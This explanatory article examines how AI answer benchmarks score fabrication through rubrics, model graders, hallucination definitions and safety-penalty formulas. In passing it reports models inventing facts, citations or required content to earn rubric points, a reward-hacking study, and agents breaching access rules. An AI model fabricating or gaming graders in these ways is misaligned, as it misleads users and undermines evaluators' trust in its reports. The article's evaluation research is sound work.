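# Whether a benchmark of AI answers should penalise fabrication separately or leave it to rubric scores and safety penalties

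## How free-text answers are graded and what counts as fabrication

A benchmark for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring a model's answers. When every question has one right answer, the rule only has to count matches. Many questions people ask chatbots have no single right answer. For these, researchers commonly use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, each worth points, that someone grades the answer against.

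Language models also fabricate, which means they invent a name, source, event or number and state it as fact. Examples include a clinical trial that never took place or a revenue figure that appears in no company report. Rubric writers cannot list in advance everything a model might invent, so benchmark designers have to decide whether to deduct points for fabrication separately or rely on the rubric, and any penalty for unsafe advice, to catch the inventions that matter. Most of the direct evidence on this choice comes from medicine and finance.

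### From answer keys to rubrics

Researchers first tested medical models on multiple-choice exams such as MedQA, whose questions imitate the US medical licensing exam. The leading models of late 2025 answered more than 92% of these questions correctly, according to *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026). That benchmark instead uses real questions from a pancreatic cancer helpline. One family asked how to decide whether a relative should stop treatment and concentrate on quality of life. A good reply could take many forms, and no answer key will match them all. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that medical uses in general often have no verifiable "ground truth" to compare an answer with.

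Rubrics come from education (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*). That survey of their use with language models distinguishes three kinds of grading. A teacher can give an essay one overall grade (holistic), mark argument and style separately (analytic), or tick the statements on a yes-or-no list that are true of it (atomic). HealthBench (Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses atomic grading, and much of the later medical work builds on it.

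HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message from the user that the model has to answer. Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation. A positive criterion earns points when the answer contains or does something required, and a negative criterion removes points when the answer contains a specified fault. The weights run from −10 to +10, as Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain. Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. The score for one answer is

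$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for positive criteria met} \;-\; \text{points for negative criteria triggered}}{\text{total points of all positive criteria}}$$

For concreteness, take a case that Ravichandran and colleagues work through. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a joint bleed that will not stop, and that blood pressure is falling despite treatment with clotting factor. The criteria they show are:

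| Criterion | Points | Verdict on the answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | Not met | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call emergency help | −10 | Triggered | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Met | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement and gives a specific dose | +8 | Not met | 0 |

The answer gets −3 points out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12. Implementations treat negative scores differently. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, describes a rule that keeps each case's negative score and limits only the average over all cases to between 0 and 1. Ravichandran and colleagues instead raise any negative answer score to 0, so a further penalty has no effect on an answer whose score is already 0 or below.

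If the same answer had also cited an invented trial of a clotting factor, its score on these four criteria would still be −0.12, because none of them concerns citations.

### The language model as grader

Grading 5,000 conversations by hand, each against a list of criteria, would take physicians a very long time for every new model, so a second language model grades them instead. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, the grader considers one criterion per call and returns a verdict of met or unmet with a short explanation. The calls are separate so that a good impression on one criterion doesn't influence the verdict on the next.

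A model grader can agree with specialists about as well as they agree with each other. Zhao and colleagues had two oncology fellows and a model grader, GPT-5, judge the same 424 criteria. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.528 between the model and the fellows, and was 0.518 between the two fellows. Specialists disagree a good deal, though. In the Japanese benchmark, two physicians gave the same verdict on only 75.6% of 911 judgments. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, reports scores of 0.779 and 0.738 for its model grader against two groups of physicians on 82,500 verdicts, using a measure where 1 is perfect. Graders can also be generous. Rao and Callison-Burch found an overall bias of +0.170 in the model's favour on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations.

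All of these figures cover only criteria that somebody had already written down, not faults missing from the list. A grader that matches a physician on every criterion can still miss an invented citation. Farrow and colleagues tested this by planting errors in answers, and often found that the score didn't change.

### Fabrication and its relatives

A fabrication is similar to an ordinary wrong answer but usually harder to check. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) contains an example of each. In the ordinary error, a model writes that 19 member states use the euro, where the annotators give 20 as the correct figure. In the fabrication, a model lists the nonexistent "chromoflare device" among three important inventions of the twentieth century and credits it with seamless colour transitions in electronic displays. A checker can correct the first answer by looking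 up the euro's membership, but the chromoflare device has no entry to look up, so the checker has to establish that it does not exist.

Fabrications may be a minority of the errors in AI answers. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic dataset, marks every faulty passage in the answers of one model, Fanar-1-9B-Instruct. Of these passages, 58.9% contradicted known facts and 11.1% were fabrications, though the share of fabrications rose to 28.7% in geography. A penalty for invented entities alone would have missed most of these errors, which helps explain why designers who add a separate hallucination penalty usually apply it to false claims in general. Fanar-1-9B-Instruct is a fairly small model, and the proportions may differ for others.

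An omission adds no false statement to an answer. The haemophilia answer left out the call for help, which a rubric can handle well because its writers knew what a good answer had to contain. Farrow and colleagues therefore list omission and fabricated evidence as different types of error.

In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), NashNova Research tests financial agents, which are language models that can search and calculate with tools, on 230 tasks. Its evaluators break each answer into single claims. For each claim, they check whether the agent's trace, the log of what its tools returned and calculated, supports it, and whether reliable evidence confirms it, contradicts it, or does neither.

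A claim is grounded if the trace supports it, whether or not it is true. If a tool returns a wrong revenue figure and the agent copies it faithfully, the claim is grounded but false, and the error came from the source, not the agent. An agent can also state a correct figure that appears nowhere in its trace, perhaps because the model learned it in training. If the benchmark had treated every ungrounded claim as a hallucination, between 42.72% and 91.45% of the flagged claims would have been false alarms, because the evidence confirmed them. *AgenticFinBench* therefore counts a claim as a hallucination only if it is both ungrounded and refuted, meaning that reliable evidence contradicts it.

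That rule can leave fabrication in the strict sense unpenalised. When the evaluators find no evidence for or against a claim, they count it as unverified and deduct nothing, so an invented report would escape penalty if it were too obscure for any source to contradict.

### Competing definitions of hallucination

Most of the literature uses the term "hallucination" rather than "fabrication", and researchers disagree on what it covers. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucination from factuality, which it defines as whether a statement matches the world. It calls a statement an "extrinsic" hallucination if it does not match the model's training data, and an "intrinsic" one if it does not match the material in the prompt.

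Bang and colleagues distinguish hallucination from factual error. In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is false after the 2024 Paris Games, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another, a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document. If it answers Paris, it has hallucinated, even though the Games did take place there. Their example closest to fabrication is a model describing Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, as known for its collection of novels.

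In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as a confident wrong answer, where "confident" only means that the answer expresses no uncertainty. They argue that a flat assertion gives readers no cue to check it, as "I'm not sure, but" would. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, whatever confidence the model expressed, 21% counted output unfaithful to a given text, and 4% counted output that contradicts itself. In a small survey of 24 researchers who were first authors on hallucination papers, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work.

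The distinction changes the counts. Kim and colleagues took questions that two small models had answered wrongly and asked them again in many phrasings. In 36% of cases, the model stayed wrong and confident throughout. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, that share fell to 4%, mostly because the model admitted uncertainty instead.

The definitions come apart on quite ordinary answers:

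| Answer | Bang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | *AgenticFinBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident description of a bookstore that does not exist | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination only if evidence contradicts it |
| Confident but outdated fact from the training data | No hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination, if the trace does not support it |
| False figure copied from a retrieved source | No hallucination | Hallucination | No hallucination, though the error can still cost points |

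What a fabrication penalty covers depends on how its designers define fabrication. The definition in *HalluLens* suits a developer who wants to know why a model went wrong, since a gap in the training data and a tendency to invent need different fixes. It seems a poor basis for deductions in a benchmark of advice, where an outdated dose can hurt a patient as much as an invented one. Some definitions are also much narrower than the term "hallucination" suggests. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains and tests models in simulated medical consultations, deducts 2 points for "hallucination" but describes it as inventing history, symptoms or findings that the patient never stated. A made-up treatment guideline would not count under that description.

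### The design question

Benchmarks that grade free-text answers have a rubric and usually some penalty for dangerous advice. Designers have taken three approaches to claims that the model made up.

One approach is to have no separate penalty for fabrication and rely on existing scores. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of second opinions on 300 published hospital cases, penalises a fabricated fact under its existing criteria, which include factual grounding and safety. Safety rules can also cover some fabrications, as with the "safety overrides" that *GAPS* (2025), another medical benchmark, applies on top of its weighted penalties.

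Another approach is to penalise fabrication separately, whether or not a rubric criterion mentions it. *ResidencyRL* deducts 2 points for fabrication and 3 points for recommending a contraindicated or harmful action. *AgenticFinBench* deducts points for refuted claims according to how much they damage the answer. Zhao and colleagues report how many answers contain a factual error, without adjusting the rubric score.

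The remaining approach considers how the model states a false claim, and scores a confident error below an admission of ignorance. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises the usual practice of checking only whether an answer is correct, which treats confident and hedged mistakes alike. In *HalluScore* (2026), annotators count "I don't know" and hedged wrong answers as errors, and reserve "hallucination" for unsupported claims presented as fact. This includes claims attributed to others with phrases like "many people believe".

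The haemophilia case shows the problem the third approach is meant to fix. A model gets nothing on the 8-point criterion if it says it does not know the dose of clotting factor, but inventing a dose scores no worse and earns 8 points if the grader accepts the number.

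## The case for leaving out a separate hallucination penalty

Designers who leave out a separate hallucination penalty seldom say why. They do explain narrower choices that are consistent with leaving it out, such as keeping the grader away from search engines or scoring only the parts of an answer that bear on the question. The full case for omission has six premises. It starts with the claim that rubric points and safety penalties already cover the fabrications that matter, and adds that a grader cannot find the others reliably or cheaply.

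### Charging an error only once

An invented fact that matters to the question makes the answer wrong on something the rubric already covers, so a separate penalty would deduct points for the same error twice. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), on grading AI agents that operate a computer, describes how one early error can spread into later criteria when criteria overlap, multiplying the deduction. The score then depends on how many criteria the error touches as well as on how serious it is. Some designers therefore put each error under a single heading. The grading rules of *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a system for summarising mental health records, do this with invented events and distorted ones.

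The case for leaving out a separate penalty depends on rubric writers foreseeing errors, and they can foresee many. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, includes criteria written to detect the errors its authors predicted for each task. Of its 1,131 mandatory criteria, 28% check that the answer avoids a particular trap. A rubric can also include a catch-all, such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria", an example from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models trained to maximise rubric scores. A separate penalty looks redundant alongside such a criterion, although the criterion's category carries only 5.0% of the rubric weight.

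The obvious objection is that rubric writers can't foresee every fabrication. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) makes this point about rubrics written by language models, whose negative criteria cover only the errors the writer anticipated. Farrow and colleagues, who found that the errors they planted often left scores unchanged, add that some clinically relevant errors are hard to spot from a rubric because spotting them takes information the criteria don't contain. A positive criterion can even reward a fabrication. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating rubrics, warns its criterion writer that a model can make up the required content if the grader checks only whether it is present.

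Other designers think a single error should be able to lower several scores. In the second-opinion benchmark by Bokov and colleagues, a clinically significant invented fact, such as a test result that appears nowhere in the case, reduces the score for factual accuracy to 0 out of 3. If the diagnosis, the conclusion or the treatment plan rests on that fact, its score is capped at 1. A report that would otherwise earn full marks on all eight criteria would see its average fall from 3 to 1.875 if its diagnosis, conclusion and treatment plan all rested on an invented biopsy result. If the fabrication affected only the factual accuracy score, the average would be 2.625. The stated reason is that coherent reasoning and tidy structure should not make up for a critical factual error.

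*Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, gives a similar rationale for letting scores fall below zero. It describes a wrong answer that also contains fabrications as "actively misleading, not merely unhelpful". On this view, one deduction is for failing to answer the question and the other is for giving the user false information. The double-counting objection is strongest where a fabrication does no more harm than an ordinary mistake on the same point.

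### Dangerous fabrications and the safety penalty

A fabrication that could hurt someone should already trigger the safety penalty. If a model invents a "safe" daily dose of paracetamol that is far too high, its answer recommends an overdose, which is equally dangerous whether or not the number was invented. *GAPS* sets the score to zero for any critical error, which includes wrong doses, contraindicated drugs and pseudoscientific therapies. Less serious errors carry smaller deductions, down to factual errors that leave the final recommendation unchanged. This scale seems to cover any false statement according to the harm it could do.

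In practice, graders check the answer against a list. Each question in *GAPS* has about seven negative criteria, roughly two of them critical, and an answer may lose almost no points for a dangerous fabrication that matches none of them. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of list for 450 questions about digital privacy and security. An answer earns points for each listed falsehood it avoids, so a model that invents a different one still gets those points. *HelpBench* acknowledges that its rubrics "cannot capture every possible misconception".

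One of their examples shows how hard the listing would be. Asked how to hide a location from an abuser, a model suggested wearing a disguise to a shop, on the grounds that "abusers rarely go to stores midday". Someone's physical safety could depend on that generalisation, and an expert probably wouldn't think of it beforehand.

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how far safety criteria and fabrication checks overlap. The study tested 30 models on records from 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer. It scored safety separately from faithfulness, meaning whether the answer distorted the patient's record or made claims about the patient that the record did not support. For follow-up care after treatment, the median model broke at least one faithfulness criterion in 50.6%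 of cases and at least one safety criterion in 16.1%, so safety criteria cannot have covered most of the unfaithful answers. In tumour staging, however, the median rate of safety violations was 87.7%.

That doesn't refute the premise, because the claims that the safety penalty missed may have been harmless. But a designer who relies on that penalty has to be fairly confident that they were. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, a model reported an inflammation of the oesophagus that nobody had confirmed, and recommended interrupting radiotherapy without establishing whether the treatment was still under way. A safety criterion could cover the recommendation to interrupt treatment, but a clinician might also act on the unconfirmed diagnosis in some other way.

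### Fabrications that seem not to matter

One argument for leaving out a separate penalty is that a fabrication matters less to the user if it affects neither the answer's correctness nor anyone's safety, so a benchmark can ignore it. A flat deduction for every false claim would penalise a wrong middle initial as much as a wrong diagnosis. Researchers who evaluate search systems have long weighted facts by importance. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes how they label each fact "vital" or "okay", according to how much a good answer needs it.

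A benchmark also has to limit what it grades. Many people who ask about a hacked account want relationship advice too, and Meiklejohn and colleagues neither reward nor penalise what a model says about relationships. *KWBench* asks whether a non-specialist who relied on an answer would "be led astray", which seems a reasonable test of whether an error deserves a deduction. *GAPS* deducts a little for any passage that matches none of the positive criteria, which would presumably cover an invented aside but also a true one.

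However, an incidental detail can make the rest of an answer more persuasive. *KWBench* treats a thorough answer that misses the central problem as riskier than an obviously incomplete one, because it creates false confidence. An invented reference may well create false confidence too. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained non-trivial errors.

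Side remarks can also do harm. Meiklejohn and colleagues faulted one low-scoring answer for calling a user's divorce "contentious" when the only evidence was a security question. How much such errors should count depends on the benchmark's purpose. An answer with invented references is of little use to someone who wants a reading list, but a patient deciding whether to go to hospital may never look at the references.

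### Finding fabrications without a reference

A separate hallucination penalty depends on the grader's ability to detect fabrication. Without a list of what exists or a source to check against, a language model grader has to judge from its training, which is likely to be weakest on obscure subjects. It may then deduct points for a genuine but little-known trial and pass a plausible invention, perversely penalising the model with broader knowledge. Giving the grader a search engine does not fully solve this problem. Farrow and colleagues built a prototype with web search, and it flagged a good deal of the original text as well as the errors they had planted.

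This premise is probably strongest where a model can draw on anything it has read, and it is much weaker where the task supplies the facts. Bokov and colleagues' graders only have to decide whether a test result or date appears in the case, because anything absent from it and not marked as a hypothesis counts as invented. Zhang and colleagues compared a model grader with three clinicians on this kind of question. The grader and the clinicians gave the same verdict on 84.80% of faithfulness criteria, against 76.30% of decision-quality criteria. Faithfulness has only two possible verdicts and decision quality up to four, so the gap overstates the difference in difficulty. Still, unsupported claims were no harder for the grader to assess than the medical judgments the rubric already requires.

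Invented and corrupted references vary in how hard they are to detect, and *HALLMARK* (2026) classifies them by how much work this takes. A single lookup exposes a reference whose identifier leads nowhere. If the identifier works but belongs to a paper by different authors, a checker has to compare two fields. Exposing a realistic reference to a paper that does not exist requires checking several sources.

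Designers can also protect obscure truths by not penalising claims merely for lacking evidence, as in *AgenticFinBench*, though some fabrications then go unpenalised. That benchmark also withdraws an accusation of fabrication if a second check finds no conflict with what the answer actually asserted. The premise rules out only a penalty that relies on an unaided grader's sense of what sounds real.

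### Repeatable criteria and open-ended searches

Other researchers can read an expert's criteria, dispute them and reapply them. A general instruction to find falsehoods leaves the grader to choose which claims to check and how thoroughly, and two graders may choose differently. *GAPS* comes closest to giving reproducibility as a reason for leaving out a separate penalty. Its three model graders run at a low randomness setting, decide by majority vote and have no access to external search, "to ensure reproducibility". The criteria come from a fixed collection of medical guidelines and the papers they are based on. With live search, the same answer could get a different score later because a web page had changed.

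Results from *HelpBench* support the idea that specific criteria are easier to apply consistently. Its model grader's scores correlated with expert scores at 0.96 on factual criteria, which name particular statements, and at 0.78 on criteria for tone and delivery, which are the same for every question. The comparison is only suggestive, because whether an answer is too long is a matter of taste, unlike whether a trial took place.

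Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) applies this reasoning fully. A model reads a summary of a synthetic patient, lists up to five diagnoses, may flag one as dangerous, and then writes a sentence of justification. Fixed rules turn the flag into a score without a grading model, so anyone can reproduce the result exactly. The developers keep the justification for reading but never score it. A model could therefore flag the right danger and cite a symptom the patient never reported without losing points.

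The same benchmark shows that auditing is useful and that repeatable scores can still be wrong. When clinicians noticed that some answers marked as failures looked sensible, the developers checked 150 cases against the medical literature. The old labels disagreed with the literature on 37 of the 142 cases it could settle, and the developers replaced them with new rules. The benchmark had returned the same wrong verdicts every time until the developers traced the mistakes, which they could do because the scoring was explicit.

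Written criteria do not remove the grader's discretion either. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) collects cases in which model graders overlooked a stated requirement or added one of their own. In one, the rubric required output in Chinese, but the grader rewarded English because the prompt was in English. *GAPS* also criticises handwritten rubrics because the people who write them choose and weight the criteria without a transparent rationale. An expert's list can therefore be hard to justify even if it is repeatable. *GAPS* gets its own criteria from an AI agent that searches the guidelines.

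### Cost and upkeep

To check a whole answer, a grader has to split it into claims and look for evidence on each. In one group of medical answers, Farrow and colleagues' prototype extracted an average of 30 claims per answer and ran a web search for each. At that rate, grading each model once on HealthBench's 5,000 conversations would take about 150,000 searches. A team that uses a catalogue instead has to add new drugs, companies and publications as they appear, or the grader will mark them as fabricated.

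Rubrics need upkeep too, though. Meiklejohn and colleagues warn that menus and platform features change quickly, so advice their rubrics reward today may be obsolete later. They left out questions whose answers depended on a particular version of an app or operating system. For *MedSafe-Dx*, reviewers read the source behind every scoring rule, and the developers then narrowed or re-cited 12 of the 24 rules. A fabrication check should therefore be judged by the extra work it adds to what a careful team already does. Designers can reduce that work by auditing a sample of answers, or by checking only references that a single lookup can show to be fabricated.

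### What would refute each premise

All six premises make claims that an experiment could test.

| Premise | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| A fabrication that matters already costs rubric points | Experts judge a planted fabrication important to the question, but the rubric score stays the same |
| A dangerous fabrication already triggers the safety penalty | Clinicians judge a planted fabrication harmful, but no safety deduction follows |
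| Any other fabrication matters less to the user | Readers trust a wrong answer more, or act differently, when it contains an incidental invention |
| A grader without sources punishes obscure truths | Such a grader flags little-known facts no more often than famous ones |
| Open-ended checks vary more than rubric grading | Different graders agree as closely on which claims are false as on which criteria an answer meets |
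| Checking costs too much | A full check adds little to the cost of producing and grading the answers |

Three of the premises also contain a judgment that no experiment can settle. Designers have to decide whether inventing a fact deserves a larger penalty than getting one wrong, how much a trivial falsehood should count, and how much a more accurate score is worth.

### A penalty in the score or a rate beside it

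A designer can leave fabrication out of the headline score and still measure it, as Zhao and colleagues do with factual errors. *MedSafe-Dx* does not measure fabrication at all, because it does not score the only free text a model writes.

Separate figures are common in research on systems that answer from retrieved documents. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) covers only how many of the required facts the answers contained, and leaves the support for their citations to a separate evaluation. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) uses a grading tool that reports both for each system:

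$$\text{nugget recall} = \frac{\text{required facts covered}}{\text{all required facts}} \qquad \text{citation support} = \frac{\text{citations that support their sentence}}{\text{all citations}}$$

A report that covers nine of ten required facts but has support for only half its citations scores 0.9 for coverage and 0.5 for citation support. Separate scores let a reader see both the strength and the weakness, which an average of 0.7 would hide.

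Zhang and colleagues keep their five dimensions separate for the same reason. When they gave 30 models the same cases with a more detailed, checklist-like request, average decision quality rose in 28 models, but average faithfulness also fell in 28. In 30.46% of the cases where a model made a better decision about the side effects of treatment, its faithfulness score dropped. A benchmark that reported only decision quality would have recorded the more detailed request as an improvement.

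Publishing a hallucination rate without deducting points for it answers some of the case for omission. Fabrications are not penalised twice, and readers can decide for themselves how much minor ones matter. The problems of detection, repeatability and cost remain, since someone still has to find the false claims, but a designer can show how uncertain the detection is. *AgenticFinBench* deducts points for refuted claims, but it also publishes the rate of hallucinated claims and an "unconfirmed" rate that adds every claim the evaluators could not verify. The unconfirmed rate is an upper limit on the hallucination rate, so a true detail too obscure to verify widens the range between them without lowering the model's score.

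## How rubric points and safety penalties divide the work

In a benchmark without a separate hallucination penalty, an answer loses rubric points if a false claim makes it wrong or incomplete on something a criterion covers. The claim also triggers the safety penalty if someone who acted on it could come to harm. A dangerous dose usually lowers the score in both ways, but some false claims don't lower it at all.

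### An invented example

Suppose a healthy adult asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) is safe to take in a day. The rubric and answers here are invented for illustration. The rubric is worth 20 points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the correct daily maximum, 4 grams | +6 |
| Warns that cold and flu remedies may also contain paracetamol | +5 |
| Tells the user to get help after an overdose even if they feel well | +5 |
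| States how long to wait between doses | +4 |

The safety penalty removes 10 points from any answer that contains harmful advice. Four answers meet the last three criteria, which are worth 14 points, and differ only in what they say about the daily maximum. Answer D gives the right figure and adds that a trial of 3,412 patients confirmed it, but no such trial took place.

| Answer | Daily maximum | Rubric points | Safety penalty | Score |
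|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 grams | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 2 grams (wrong but cautious) | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| C | 8 grams (dangerous) | 14 | −10 | 4 |
| D | 4 grams, citing an invented trial | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The scores of B and C seem reasonable, since both answers get the maximum wrong and lose 6 points, but only C could damage someone's liver. But D ties with A. No criterion concerns trials, so D loses no rubric points for the invention, and a healthy adult who takes 4 grams because of it is no worse off than one who believed answer A. Even a perfect grader would give D 20 points, because neither part of the score covers a harmless fabrication that no criterion mentions.

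Ties like this occur in real benchmarks. Farrow and colleagues collected 380 pairs of answers to HealthBench questions in which an original answer and a copy with a planted error had received the same score. They selected the pairs for being tied, so the count doesn't measure how common such ties are.

The tie also depends on how the rubric is worded. If it offered 2 more points for citing evidence, D would beat A by 22 to 20 unless the grader checked that the trial existed. But designers who expect invented citations can write a negative criterion for them. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on summarising clinical research, penalises citations that the agent fabricated or never retrieved, so D would lose points there. Such a criterion is easy to justify when every question calls for sources, but someone writing a paracetamol rubric has less reason to think of it.

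### Four forms of safety penalty

Benchmarks differ in how they score an answer when a grader finds something harmful in it. Let $P$ be the rubric points the answer earned. The last column applies each form of penalty to answer C, which earned 14 points, using illustrative penalty sizes.

| Form | Score of a harmful answer | Answer C |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | $\max(0,\ P - d)$, where $d$ is the deduction | 4, if $d = 10$ |
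| Score cap | $\min(P,\ c)$, where $c$ is the highest score allowed | 5, if $c = 5$ |
| Zeroing | $0$ | 0 |
| Multiplication | $P \times (1 - v)^2$, where $v$ is the share of the answer that is harmful | 7.9, if $v = 1/4$ |

Answers A, B and D score 20, 14 and 20 under all four forms, so a harsher safety penalty does not lower D's score.

When penalties are subtracted, good content can make up for harmful content, and it can do so more fully when the rubric is worth more points. The 10-point penalty is half the value of the paracetamol rubric, but if the rubric were worth 60 points and C earned 54 of them, C would keep 44 points, or 73% of the maximum. HealthBench's scoring formula works this way. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, the penalty's share of the maximum varies less because every question has between 10 and 12 positive points. An answer that recommends a treatment for a specific patient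 loses 3 points, which is 25% to 30% of the maximum.

A cap takes the most points from answers that are otherwise good. C falls from 14 points to 5, while a sketchy answer that recommends the same dangerous 8 grams but earns only 4 points loses nothing.

When an error sets the score to zero, points earned elsewhere can't offset it, so designers tend to reserve zeroing for the worst errors and combine it with milder penalties. In the web tasks of *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, each failed item subtracts 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 from the score, and a fatal failure reduces it to zero.

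### Levels of harm in *GAPS*

*GAPS* also combines subtraction with zeroing, and defines its levels of harm in detail. The published version has 92 questions about non-small cell lung cancer and 1,691 criteria. A question has about 12 positive criteria on average, in three tiers: content the answer must have (such as the right treatment), qualifications it should have, and extras that are nice to have. *GAPS* grades the negative criteria by the question "What is the risk if a user acts on this?"

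| Level | Meaning | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Off-topic or too generic to help | Small deduction |
| S2 | A factual or logical error that leaves the final recommendation unchanged (a "near miss") | Larger deduction |
| S3 | A plausible but inferior recommendation, such as a second-line therapy when a first-line one is clearly indicated | Largest deduction |
| S4 | A dangerous recommendation, such as a contraindicated drug or a wrong dose | Score becomes 0 |

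Let $h_i$ be 1 if the answer meets positive criterion $i$, and $g_j$ be 1 if it triggers negative criterion $j$. With weights $w_i$ for the positive criteria and $\lambda_j$ for the penalties, the score is

$$S = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i h_i - \sum_j \lambda_j g_j}{\sum_i w_i}\right)\right)$$

unless the answer triggers any S4 criterion, in which case $S = 0$. The penalties satisfy $\lambda_{S1} < \lambda_{S2} < \lambda_{S3}$, but *GAPS* specifies only this order and not their sizes. Because the formula clips negative scores to 0, a thin answer with several lesser errors can end up level with one that recommends a lethal dose.

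Answer D's invented trial meets the definition of S2 because it is a factual error that leaves the recommendation unchanged. But graders deduct for an S2 error only when it matches a listed criterion, and a question has between 2.0 and 2.3 of those on average. Unless one of them covers an invented trial, D would lose at most the small S1 deduction.

The safety criteria cover some omissions as well as harmful statements. Graders count a criterion as triggered if the answer endorses, implies or fails to refute an unsafe action. To test this, *GAPS* rewrites some questions to include a false premise, such as that the patient has already started a contraindicated drug. A model that accepts the premise commits an S4 error. When questions about treatment decisions contained similar misinformation, the average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

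Scoring an answer zero for a critical error makes a benchmark sensitive to a few verdicts. The rate of S4 errors for Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, rose from 3.3% on factual questions to 25% on the hardest ones, where the evidence is incomplete. The hardest group has only seven questions and about 16 critical criteria, so the 25% probably represents four verdicts. Each zero given to an otherwise perfect answer lowers the group's average by 0.14. The majority verdict of the model graders agreed with clinical experts on 90% of criteria. That is good agreement for ordinary criteria, but a single false alarm on a critical one reduces the whole answer's score to zero.

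### Multiplying by a violation rate

Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, uses multiplication. The benchmark tests agents that search a simulated company's records and must respect limits on who could see what, and when. The violations it counts are breaches of access rules, such as opening a record that an employee's role does not permit, or one created after the date in question. The score is

$$S_{\text{adj}} = \left(w_a S_{\text{answer}} + w_t S_{\text{trajectory}}\right)(1 - v)^2$$

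Here $S_{\text{answer}}$ measures whether the answer is right, $S_{\text{trajectory}}$ measures whether the agent looked in the right places, and $w_a$ and $w_t$ are their weights. The violation rate $v$ runs from 0 to 1 and covers all the agent's tool calls.

| Violation rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.06 |

Flynt squares the factor $1 - v$, where $v$ is the violation rate, so that an agent cannot make up for frequent violations with correct answers. For small rates, $(1-v)^2$ is close to $1 - 2v$, so each percentage point of violations lowers the score by about 2%. On questions about what a particular employee could have known, the agent's violation rate was 12.4%, and the penalty lowered its average score from 0.468 to 0.359. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) also uses a multiplier, based on the agent's average adherence to rules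 on tools, resources and the flow of information.

The multiplier penalises some violations twice, since it applies even when they have already lowered the trajectory score. But Flynt does not seem to have applied it consistently. In one published case, an agent committed seven access violations and got an adjusted score of 0.230, which is what the formula gives before the multiplier is applied.

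A false claim that breaks no access rule leaves the multiplier at 1. In another of Flynt's cases, an agent broke no access rule but said that a certain page had not been created, without opening the page, which did exist. Two model graders that saw only the question and the answer scored the answer 0.9 and 0.85. The answer score, $S_{\text{answer}}$, was 0, and it captured the error because the question was about that page. If the agent had made the same false claim in passing, the claim might not have lowered either $S_{\text{answer}}$ or the multiplier.

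A violation rate suits behaviour that an agent repeats many times, such as tool calls. It seems a poor fit for written advice, where a single sentence can cause all the harm. If an answer makes 30 claims and one of them recommends a lethal dose, $v$ is 1/30 and the multiplier is 0.93. A model could reduce the penalty further by adding harmless claims.

### Limiting the criteria that rest on a fabrication

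Bokov and colleagues cap individual criteria rather than the whole score. A consequential fabrication, such as the invented biopsy result, sets factual accuracy to 0 and limits the diagnosis, conclusion and treatment plan to 1 point out of 3 if they depend on it. The same limit applies to the reasoning criterion, and to clinical safety if the fabrication creates a risk of unsafe treatment or of missing an important threat.

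Their instructions to physicians give the example of a report that presents a raised C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) and acute kidney injury as findings, and uses them to support a diagnosis, although the case mentions neither. Suppose such a report would otherwise earn full marks. If its reasoning, diagnosis, conclusion and treatment plan all rest on the invented findings and the treatment becomes unsafe, its average over the eight criteria falls from 3 to

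$$\frac{0 + 5 \times 1 + 2 \times 3}{8} = 1.375$$

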